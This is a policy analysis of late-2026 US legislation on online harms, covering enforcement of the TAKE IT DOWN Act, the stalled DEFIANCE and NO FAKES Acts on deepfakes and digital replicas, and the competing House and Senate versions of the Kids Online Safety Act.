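The platforms' duty began on May 19, 2026. A week earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had sent reminders to major companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Reddit (FTC, 2026). The next day the agency sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, reported the first seizures of web domains under the Act in June (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026). In September the FTC told victims to report any platform that had not responded within 48 hours, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs them to a dedicated website. The agency does not appear to have announced a penalty against a major platform by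 early December. That could reflect good compliance, slow investigations or a reluctance to pursue large companies, and six months is too short to tell which.

No company appears to have challenged the takedown duty in court either, but that is weak evidence that the duty is legal. Platforms that endorsed the law and are immune from liability for removing too much have little reason to sue. A user who sued over the removal of a lawful image would have to argue that the government was responsible for a private company's decision.

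A challenge would have some basis. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) reviews cases on state laws and finds that courts have treated laws requiring platforms to remove content because of its subject as probably unconstitutional. The government would answer that nonconsensual sexual images are different from ordinary speech, and it could cite the state rulings on the crime. A platform might also invoke Section 230, which the Act does not expressly change. Greeno (2025), a law journal note, concludes that Section 230 would not block enforcement, though the takedown duty is in tension with some of that law's purposes.

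The closest court case so far concerns a state law, Minnesota's ban on nudify tools, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged on First Amendment grounds. A judge ruled against xAI in September, finding that a company that waits almost three months to sue cannot claim irreparable harm. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticized that finding. Because the ruling was based on xAI's delay, it gives little guidance on whether the federal takedown duty would survive in court.

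### Why the House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act

In May 2025, the day after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, advocates thought the DEFIANCE Act was on a "gliding path", as Axios (2025) reported. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee on May 21 and has stayed there. The Senate passed its own version on January 13, 2026, weeks after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted large numbers of sexualized images of real women on the social network X. Nine days later, Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, came to the Capitol to ask the House to act.

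Almost everyone who could schedule the bill has praised it. Speaker Mike Johnson supported it in January, according to Garcia's *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law*. In July he told reporters that he still supported it but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*. Jordan called it a "very important piece of legislation" and said he was talking to Lee about it, but gave no date.

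The most widely reported explanation is that Republican leaders do not want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign in 2028. Four people working on the bill told Politico this in July, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Lee, the bill's lead Republican, did not dismiss the idea but said it should not stop a vote. Ocasio-Cortez has said that, under both parties' leadership, her staff were told other bills "can't move" because of her name, according to TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*.

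This account is plausible, but it comes from the bill's sponsor and anonymous supporters, and it does not fully explain the bill's history. The same committee took no action on the 2024 version, when a presidential campaign by Ocasio-Cortez was a more distant prospect. ProPublica's *H.R.7569* shows that version going to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, with four Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, and no action after that.

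In the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez blamed the calendar for the 2024 failure, saying negotiators were making "real breakthroughs" when the Congress ended. But the House had more than five months to act after the Senate's 2024 vote, and it has had almost eleven months since the Senate's second vote. Lack of time can explain a missed vote in December better than it can explain why a committee never held a markup.

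Disagreement over the text may also have stalled the bill, though there is little public evidence of it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in June 2024 that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, but the Senate passed the bill a month later. Lee answered this concern in January 2026, saying in a story that ArcaMax carried that the bill "is not a cause of action against a tech company" and leaves Section 230 alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which criticized the TAKE IT DOWN Act's takedown rule, endorsed the 2024 version of DEFIANCE because it would have little effect on valuable speech. OpenAI became the first AI company to back the bill, according to the sponsors' Senate Judiciary Committee release, *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*. Semblen found no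 member of Congress on record against it. Members could still be objecting privately, for example to the size of the damages or to suits over possession, and a chair who wanted to spare them a public fight would act much as Jordan has.

Johnson could also bypass Jordan's committee. The Senate's version is at the House desk, so he could schedule it under suspension without a markup. The bill has nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on the same subject, received 409 House votes. Speakers usually defer to the committee chair, but the choice is Johnson's, so the delay is best understood as a decision by both Johnson and Jordan not to advance the bill.

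The clearest difference from the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that no powerful Republican has made the DEFIANCE Act a priority in the House. Victims, including Francesca Mani, campaigned for both bills. In *DEFIANCE Act Gains Momentum*, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which says it wrote the bill with members of Congress and survivors, cites a White House roundtable as a sign of support, but a roundtable puts less pressure on a committee chair than the First Lady's public campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

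Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, joined Durbin in June to file the DEFIANCE Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill, as reported in Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask again for a House vote, but on December 2 the bill was still at the House desk. If this Congress ends without a vote, the bill will have to be reintroduced with new lead sponsors in the Senate, because Graham died in July and Durbin retires in January.

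## Voice and likeness: the NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas, realistic computer-made copies of their voice or appearance. It goes well beyond the sexual images covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act to include cloned singers, fake celebrity endorsements and invented speeches by politicians. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, 2026 without a dissenting vote. Ted Cruz, a committee member, blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 and again on November 17.

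### Four versions in three years

Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis, two Democrats and two Republicans, circulated a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, six months after a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd spread on streaming services. They introduced a bill in 2024, a second in April 2025 and the current one, S. 4591, on May 20, 2026.

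The definition of a replica widened early on. The draft covered only copies "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person. The 2024 bill covered "highly realistic" copies that are "readily identifiable" as someone, and the later bills kept that wording. A viewer who can spot a fake on close inspection may still find it highly realistic, so the newer test probably covers more videos.

The later bills narrowed the draft's fairly general exceptions for news, documentaries and satire by attaching conditions to each. A replica in a news report must be relevant to the story. A documentary may not create the false impression that the person took part. Satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest.

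The hearing on the draft shows the interests behind these changes most clearly. According to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026), six witnesses in April 2024 urged senators to balance artists' control over their likenesses against the First Amendment. They included the head of Warner Music, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the film studios' trade association, and Ramsey (2024), a law professor who studies conflicts between trademark law and free expression. The documentary exception lets a studio recreate the subject of a biographical film but generally not put a cloned singer on the soundtrack, which protects record labels. Some commentators wanted tighter conditions, including an analysis from Antonin Scalia Law School that argued every exception should apply only when the replica does not mislead consumers.

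According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, the sponsors' 2026 changes add a counter-notice procedure to protect free speech, exempt libraries, archives and research institutions so that the bill does not hinder the study of replicas, and make technical fixes for music streaming services. The exemption does not protect other speakers. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* says the revisions and new co-sponsors may give the bill its "strongest chance yet of enactment".

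The committee also added protection at the June markup for people whose replica resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. None of these changes altered the core definition or the satire exception, the parts free-speech groups most wanted to change.

### What the bill would do

The text that Coons and Blackburn offered at the markup, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), gives the right to every human being, "living or dead". People can license the right but cannot sell it outright during their lives. A license must be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. It can last at most ten years, or five for a minor, whose license also needs court approval. Union contracts that deal with digital replicas are exempt from these limits. After a person dies, the right lasts ten years, and its holder can renew it for five years at a time until 70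 years after the death. Each renewal requires proof of recent authorized use, but a film or recording still on sale is enough.

The bill would create liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public and for distributing a product designed mainly to copy a specific person without permission. The person copied could sue, and so could a record label that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist. Section 230 would not protect platforms, because it exempts intellectual property laws and the bill is written to be one. A site that hosts users' uploads would become liable only after it receives a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one.

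Damages depend on who the defendant is. The court would award the amount below or the victim's actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater.

| Defendant | Damages for each work containing the replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 |
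| An online service that did not | $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |

If each viewing counts as a separate transmission, 150 viewings would reach the $750,000 limit.

The bill would stop states from creating new claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. Claims that existed under state law on January 2, 2025 would survive, including those under Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act, from which the sponsors took some of their ideas. States could also keep passing laws on sexual and election-related replicas. These exceptions made the bill easier for state officials to accept, but NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that companies would not get the uniform national standard the sponsors had promised.

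### A satirical video of a mayor

Suppose a resident makes an AI video in which the city's mayor, in a cloned voice, announces that the city will stop repairing potholes and protect them as wetlands. The resident posts it anonymously on a video site, labeled "AI parody". The mayor wants it removed.

The video is almost certainly a digital replica. It is new and computer-generated, and the mayor is readily identifiable and never gave the speech. The absurd announcement makes no difference, because the definition concerns how realistic the face and voice are. A drawn cartoon of the mayor would fall outside the definition. The label does not help, because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defense.

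The satire exception probably applies, because the video mocks an elected official's record on roads. But the bill does not define satire, "bona fide" or the public interest, so the mayor could argue that some residents believed the announcement and that deceiving them does not serve the public. The documentary exception expressly excludes works that create a false impression of authenticity. The satire exception has no such limit, which helps the resident, but a court could still find the deception contrary to the public interest. The news exception would cover a local station that showed the clip in a report about the dispute.

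To get the video removed, the mayor sends the site a notice, signed by hand or electronically, that identifies the video and states a good-faith belief that it is an unauthorized replica and that no exception applies. If the mayor knowingly misstates any of this, or fails to consider the exceptions in good faith, the resident can claim at least $25,000. That is a stronger penalty than the TAKE IT DOWN Act has for false complaints. But the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in a July 2025 coalition letter (CDT, 2025) that the 2025 version did not require the notice to be objectively reasonable. The current text has the same weakness, because a mayor who sincerely but wrongly believed that the video was not satire would owe nothing.

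The site then has to remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" to keep its protection from lawsuits. It must tell both parties and remove identical copies that users upload later, which it finds by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Because those fingerprints contain no information about context, the site would also have to remove the same file if a neighbor reposted it to warn people that the speech was fake.

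If the site leaves the video up and a court later rejects the satire defense, the site owes $25,000, or up to $750,000 if it has not made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules. A site that reasonably believed the material was not a replica owes only actual damages. This video is clearly a replica and the only doubt is whether it is satire, so that limit does not apply and a cautious site would remove the video.

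To get the video back, the resident has to file a counter-notice, physically signed in front of a notary. It must give the resident's contact details, including an address, and state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, with a short explanation of why the satire exception applies. The resident must also consent to a federal court's jurisdiction and agree to accept legal papers from the mayor. The site sends the mayor a copy before restoring the video, so the resident is no longer anonymous.

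The site may restore the video after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. If the mayor sues before then, the video must stay down. If the resident loses in court, they owe at least $5,000 and the mayor's legal fees. If the resident wins, the mayor pays the resident's legal fees only if the court finds that the mayor did not sue in good faith. The video is probably lawful, but it would still be offline for two weeks or more, and by then the city council might have voted on the road budget.

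The mayor can find out who the resident is even if the resident never files a counter-notice. If the mayor's paperwork is in order, a court clerk must issue a subpoena ordering the site to identify the resident, and no judge has to review the claim first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) warned in *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, a post about the 2025 version of the bill, that people have used a similar copyright procedure to go after their critics.

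### The satire objection and the replies

When Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill in September, Cruz argued that it might cover the AI videos that President Trump shares or satire from sites such as The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Cruz is right that a realistic fake video from either source would count as a replica and depend on the satire exception. The exception would probably protect most such videos in court, but it does not settle how a platform would respond to a complaint.

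Civil-liberties groups from the left and right made a similar argument in a June 2026 letter to the Judiciary Committee. The signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE, the R Street Institute and EFF, which said the bill would allow a "heckler's veto" over lawful speech. FIRE's John Coleman, a former lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, has separately called the bill a real threat to free expression. NetChoice argued that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 in damages would push platforms to remove too much.

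Some of the critics' claims are too strong. According to CyberScoop, the coalition claimed that the bill would make it illegal until nearly 2100 to post the AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. That assumes that the satire exception wouldn't protect the post and that whoever inherited the pope's rights would renew them twelve times. The EFF post on the letter also warned that people could sign away their likenesses by clicking through a platform's terms of service. A click can count as a signature under federal law, but the license would still have to describe the uses and would expire after ten years.

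A remark by one of the bill's supporters is better evidence for the objection. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said at the June markup that the bill was needed to stop an AI ad attacking Representative Becca Balint because the ad "was not satire". Balint, also of Vermont, is one of the bill's House sponsors. The ad may well have been deceptive, but Welch was judging whether an attack on a political ally was satire, and the bill would let Balint make the same judgment when sending a notice.

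Blackburn replied to Cruz that the bill does not threaten free speech and is a tool against scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Coons has stressed how much the text has changed and called it a "real compromise". The National Association of Broadcasters, whose members depend on the news exception, told congressional leaders in a June letter that the bill preserves First Amendment protections (Patience, 2026, *Broadcasters Support NO FAKES Act*). In *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, the Recording Industry Association of America, the record labels' trade group, presented the committee vote as evidence of broad consensus. SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter supporting the bill. According to the Scalia Law School analysis, the argument that victims can already sue under state law overlooks the bill's main purpose, which is to let performers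 get fakes removed without suing.

The bill's text exempts satire, which gives its sponsors a good answer to critics who say it bans satire, but they have a weaker answer to the concern that platforms will remove lawful satire before any court rules. Senators could reduce that risk while keeping the new right, for example by allowing electronic signatures on counter-notices and limiting damages for platforms that reasonably believed an exception applied.

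### Why a unanimous vote did not lead to passage

The committee approved the bill by voice vote, so no senator had to record a position. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that Republicans Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns at the markup, mostly about free speech. Padilla thought the text had improved substantially but wanted its duties better tailored to streaming services, video games and small platforms. Senators with doubts can let a bill out of committee and still object on the floor, so the vote meant only that nobody wanted to stop the bill that day.

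The 22-member committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote, but any one of the 100 senators can block passage by unanimous consent. The bill reached the Senate calendar on June 24 with 16 sponsors, eight from each party, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It probably has many more supporters, perhaps the 60 needed to end debate, but Senate leaders would have had to use up to a week of floor time to find out. About 20 percent of committee-approved bills become law, and the voice vote is weak evidence that this bill's chances are much better, because four committee members have stated reservations.

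Blackburn's strategy also slowed the bill. In June she was negotiating with the White House to combine it with children's safety rules and preemption of some state AI laws, which made it depend on a larger and more divisive deal. That deal failed over the summer, after Cruz told Trump that the package could not pass the Senate, according to Raw Story. Blackburn did not ask for unanimous consent until September 30, more than three months after the committee vote.

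Coons argued that day that the bill had been through every normal step, and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her, "but at least as of now, I object". His objection may have been about more than free speech. He and Blackburn had been at odds since 2025, when a deal between them on blocking state AI laws collapsed. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee and has his own plans for AI legislation. All of this gave him less reason to settle quickly, though the satire problem is still real.

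Two years earlier, Cory Booker had done the same thing to Cruz. On September 25, 2024, Cruz asked the Senate to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, and Booker objected (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024). Cruz's staff publicized the objection in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*. Booker later gave way under public pressure, but Cruz has faced less of it. The best-known supporters of the NO FAKES Act are musicians, actors and their employers, whom a senator can resist more easily than the teenage victims who campaigned for the earlier bill.

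Cruz objected again seven weeks after his first objection, with the same result. If he had dropped his objection, Lee or Schmitt could have objected instead, and the House would still have had to act. The House version, H.R. 8915, went to the House Judiciary Committee, where the DEFIANCE Act has stalled. If the bill does not pass by January 3, it will have to start again without two of its Senate sponsors, Tillis and Durbin, who are retiring.

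## Children's online safety: the Kids Online Safety Act and its House rival

One senator stopped the NO FAKES Act, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is held up by a disagreement between the House and Senate. The Senate passed its version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and the House passed a weaker one by 267 to 117 in June 2026. Both would require online platforms to protect users under 17, but only the Senate's would impose a duty of care, which House leaders reject. KOSA is mainly a social media bill, but it covers the algorithms that choose what children see, and the House combined its version with rules on AI chatbots.

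### The Senate vote and the House's refusal, 2022 to 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who also leads the NO FAKES Act, introduced KOSA in 2022. It did not reach the Senate floor in that Congress. In May 2024 supporters tried and failed to attach it to a must-pass aviation bill. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, sought unanimous consent, but Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, would not agree. In mid-July Wyden's office thought the bill was improving, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids’ Bill* (2024), while Paul said Schumer was free to bring it to the floor.

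Schumer combined KOSA with two other bills, including COPPA 2.0, which would extend a 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), Paul accepted that the sponsors wanted to protect children but called their bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences". The Senate passed the combined bill on July 30, with only Paul, Wyden and Mike Lee voting no.

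The House Energy and Commerce Committee had canceled a markup of KOSA in June. The encyclopedia article *Kids Online Safety Act* mentions speculation that the real dispute was between the committee and Republican leaders over a separate privacy bill. The committee approved a House version on September 18, and Bill Sponsor's bill tracker, *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024), lists no later action for it. Speaker Mike Johnson never scheduled a vote. He said in December that lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care would not "open the door for violations of free speech", according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The bill expired in January 2025.

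### The House writes its own version

Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced their bill, S. 1748, in May 2025. Schumer and the new majority leader, John Thune, co-sponsored it. In June, Blackburn filed the text as an amendment to the Republicans' budget bill, but the final law did not include it.

House Republicans then wrote their own KOSA, H.R. 6484. Unlike the Senate bill, it had no duty of care, overrode many state laws, and made platforms responsible only for users they actually knew were minors or whose age they had deliberately ignored. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2026), forty state attorneys general supported the Senate bill and told Congress they could not accept the House bill's override of state law or its lack of a duty of care.

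In March 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, added this version to a 12-bill package called the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The committee approved it on March 5 on a party-line vote. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, complained that it "actually bans any duty of care at the Federal or state level", according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. The same day, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent. According to The Washington Times (2026), COPPA 2.0, at least, had a chance of becoming law that year.

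A party-line bill could not get the two-thirds vote that suspension of the rules requires, so Guthrie negotiated with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat. On June 22 they announced a compromise. Guthrie accepted a stricter test for when a platform knows a user's age, let states pass stronger laws, and added privacy protections and a register of data brokers. Pallone accepted a bill without a duty of care. Blumenthal called the new text "dead in the Senate" the same day, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

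The House passed the package a week later, with 267 of the 384 members voting in favor, 11 more than the 256 needed. This was the full House's first vote on children's online safety in this long effort, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*.

The Senate bill had been waiting for Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and supports it, to schedule a markup. At a rally in May, parents who blame social media for their children's deaths chanted "Mark it up!" at him. The committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on August 5 (CT Mirror, 2026). Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew an amendment on mental health resources so that the bill could pass without additions. Blackburn told the committee that the bill had 75 co-sponsors.

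### A duty of care or reasonable policies

The two bills overlap substantially. Both would require platforms to give minors protective settings, give parents tools to supervise accounts, and answer reports of harm by a deadline. Under the House bill, for example, minors could hide their online status, limit who can contact them, and turn off personalized recommendations. The most protective setting would be the default, and an outside auditor would check each platform every year.

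The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), which compares the KOSA part of the House package with the Senate bill as amended in August.

| | House version (H.R. 7757) | Senate version (S. 1748) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address listed harms | Use "reasonable care" in designing features, to prevent and reduce listed harms |
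| Listed harms | Severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, tobacco, alcohol and gambling; financial harm from deception | The same, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety related to it |
| Platforms | Social media | Also online games, messaging apps and video streaming |
| When a platform "knows" a user is a minor | It knew or should have known | It knew, or objective circumstances fairly implied it |
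| Last vote | House, 267–117, June 29, 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote, August 5, 2026 |

The House package has separate rules for online games, so its coverage is closer to the Senate bill's than it looks. The larger difference is in the main duty. A platform can satisfy the House rule by writing suitable policies and enforcing them, even if children are harmed. The Senate rule concerns how a company builds its product, and a regulator could use evidence of harm to argue that the company did not take enough care.

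Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few videos about dieting. The app's algorithm recommends more, autoplay keeps them playing late into the night, and she develops an eating disorder. Because eating disorders are among the harms the Senate bill lists, the FTC could investigate whether the company took reasonable care in designing these features. The company might defend itself by showing that it had tested them on teenagers and changed them when it found problems.

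The House bill's list does not include eating disorders, so the company would not need a policy on them. But it would have to set her account to the most protective options by default, including limits on design features that encourage compulsive use, which might have prevented the whole episode. If she changed the settings, or if the company followed the rules and they did not work, the FTC could not take action under the bill.

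Blackburn calls the House bill "toothless", which is an exaggeration, since every large social media company would have to comply with its rules on default settings. Its supporters overstate what it does. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who leads the House version, told members that it addressed eating disorders and self-harm, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Neither is among the bill's four listed harms, and the text explicitly states that the list does not create a duty of care.

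### When a platform knows a user's age

Most of the duties in both bills apply only when a platform knows that a user is a minor, so the definition of "know" determines how many children the bills protect. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains the two tests the House has used. Under the original test, "willful disregard", the government would probably have to prove that a company believed a user was very likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Under the June test, "should have known", it would have to prove only that a reasonably diligent company would have found out.

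A user might give her age as 19 when she signs up, then post about her eighth-grade homework and follow her middle school's accounts. Under the willful disregard test, the company is probably safe if nobody there looked at her account. Under the June test, a regulator could argue that the company's systems held enough information to show that she was a child. Josh Golin, who runs the child advocacy group Fairplay, told The Record that the weaker standard had let platforms collect data from children under 13 simply because the children gave a false age.

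The House's new wording is close to the Senate's "fairly implied" test. The Senate bill would also direct the FTC to issue guidance on what counts as knowledge, which would help smaller platforms.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The June compromise also largely settled the dispute over state law. The House's earlier text capped state protections at the federal level, and in March Democrats feared that it would stop states from imposing their own duties of care. The June text overrides state laws only where they conflict with it, and it preserves those that give minors more protection. It also preserves state contract, tort and product liability law, the basis of many lawsuits against social media companies. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a state law barring gaming platforms from limiting users' purchases, which federal law would probably override. A state could still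 give parents more control than the federal rules require.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, objected in June that the House bill would help companies get cases thrown out, including ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The bill's text gives little support for this, because its denial of a duty of care applies only to the federal rule on listed harms and a separate section protects state lawsuits. Pallone also told the House that he and Guthrie had written the bill so that states could enact a duty of care and pending lawsuits could continue. A company could still tell a jury that it had been careful enough because it met the federal standard, which may be what worries families who are suing.

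### Who supports which version

The June changes moved some groups closer to the House bill but did not win over its main critics.

Parents who have lost children have been KOSA's most effective advocates. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son David killed himself after online bullying, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet lawmakers. The Record credits parents with a pivotal role in the negotiations that removed the House's override of state law. During the June debate, Guthrie recognized Molak and another mother in the gallery and said their voices had helped shape the legislation. Parents' groups still want the duty of care, but other child advocates were willing to accept the House version, and 15 children's and medical groups wrote to the committee supporting it on the day of the vote.

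The state attorneys general had asked for two changes and got one. They had argued that requiring companies to have policies would change little because many already have policies on the same harms and children are still injured, according to JD Supra's summary of their letter, *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, remained opposed after June. Only one of the state's five House members, Jim Himes, voted for the bill.

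LGBTQ groups were among KOSA's strongest early opponents. They feared that a hostile state attorney general would treat material about being gay or transgender as harmful to children and use the duty of care to force it offline. In 2024 the sponsors left enforcement of that duty to the FTC alone, and several large groups dropped their opposition. Others still oppose the bill because the FTC's leadership changes with the president.

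Platforms mostly prefer the House version, though Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the Senate's in 2024. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are used to a "reasonable" standard, while the Senate's duty of care has been tested less in court. NetChoice, which also criticized the NO FAKES Act, called the House text a real effort to improve on the Senate's but said it still did not satisfy the First Amendment. The cost to large companies would be modest, because Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat already offer many of the safeguards. Supporters of a law respond that companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards at any time, and the Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some of them do not work as described.

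Civil-liberties groups oppose both versions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and EFF instead want Congress to limit how much data companies collect about everyone, or at least about children.

### The free-speech objection

The sponsors describe the duty of care as a rule about design. Critics reply that many of the listed harms depend on what a child sees. Suppose two video apps have identical autoplay, but one shows cooking videos and the other shows videos that glamorize extreme dieting. Only the second is likely to contribute to an eating disorder, so only its owner is likely to face a lawsuit, even though the apps differ only in the speech on them. A court that agreed with the critics would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

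Critics expect KOSA, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, to lead companies to remove too much. A platform cannot tell in advance which dieting videos a regulator will consider harmful, so the easiest way to show reasonable care may be to hide the whole subject from minors, including advice on recovering from an eating disorder. CDT's Kate Ruane told The Record that KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship". John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has taken no position on the bill, said that the meaning of "reasonable" could change from one administration to the next.

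Blumenthal responds that the bill is "content neutral" and would not let the FTC or state attorneys general sue over speech. The sponsors have also narrowed the duty over the years, so that it now covers depression and anxiety only when they are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. Some courts have found that limits on platforms' design features do not restrict speech at all.

This is a strong defense of the provisions on compulsive use, because infinite scroll and constant notifications keep a child online whatever the content is. It is weaker for the provisions on eating disorders and suicidal behavior, where design and content are hard to separate. A court could uphold the compulsive use provisions and strike down the others.

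The House version avoids the hardest part of this problem by leaving out mental health. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted a stronger bill, defended its protections as "not ones written to be struck down in court". FIRE still opposes it. Its legislative director, Carolyn Iodice, said in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that the government can pursue people who misuse a platform but cannot "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". House drafters clearly expected a legal challenge, since they gave the federal trial court in Washington sole jurisdiction over constitutional claims and added a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

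### The age-verification objection

Both versions include a disclaimer that they do not require platforms to verify ages. EFF's Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that the House package would still push platforms to check everyone's age. A company that is liable for minors it "should have known" about has to work out which users are minors, which means checking adults too. It might ask for a driver's license, scan faces or analyze behavior. Each method reduces adults' privacy, and people who lack identification or have good reason to stay anonymous could lose access.

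The sponsors can point to the denial clause, and the House package also states that nothing in it requires companies to collect age information they do not already gather. A company could avoid age checks by giving every user the protective settings, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. That would work for private accounts and similar settings, but adults would probably resist parental controls, and platforms would lose money if recommendations were off by default for everyone.

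Mullin's argument is more convincing, since neither clause protects a company that failed to notice a 13-year-old. The June compromise strengthened the objection, because "should have known" gives companies more reason to check ages than "willful disregard" did. Child advocates won this point over privacy groups, who wanted the opposite.

How courts would rule is uncertain. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. But some lower courts have applied strict scrutiny to laws that limit minors' access to ordinary platforms, and have struck them down.

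### Where the bills stood in the lame duck

Just before the pre-election recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass S. 1748 by unanimous consent, and Paul objected, as he had in 2024. On October 9, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described the duty of care as a red line for members in both chambers. House and Senate committee staff had been meeting on several subjects, possibly including this one. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to add a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which would have given negotiators another dispute to settle.

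Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote since then. As of early December, the Senate had not acted on the KIDS Act or given S. 1748 floor time. Blackburn's talks with the White House about support for KOSA in exchange for an override of some state AI laws had failed over the summer. Both bills will expire on January 3.

Parents have continued to press Congress. Connecticut is to receive money from a settlement with Meta, but advocates there still want Congress to pass Blumenthal's bill quickly, Hagen reported in October (*After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, 2026).

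### Why two large majorities produced no law

The 91 senators and the 267 House members voted for different bills, since the House has never voted on a duty of care and the Senate has never voted on the KIDS Act. Members of each chamber could go on record for children's safety without deciding whether to accept the other chamber's terms. Some House members voted yes while hoping for a different final text. Schrier said during the debate that she was still calling for a duty of care, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat who has worked on KOSA for years, hoped the Senate would adopt "a very strong bill".

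The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoided this problem because the House passed the Senate's text unchanged. With KOSA, one side has to give way, and both have reasons to wait. The Senate sponsors fear that a weak law would end the pressure for a strong one, and lawsuits against the companies are meanwhile making progress. House leaders think a duty of care would restrict speech and expose companies to many negligence suits. If no bill passes, neither side has to explain a concession to its supporters.

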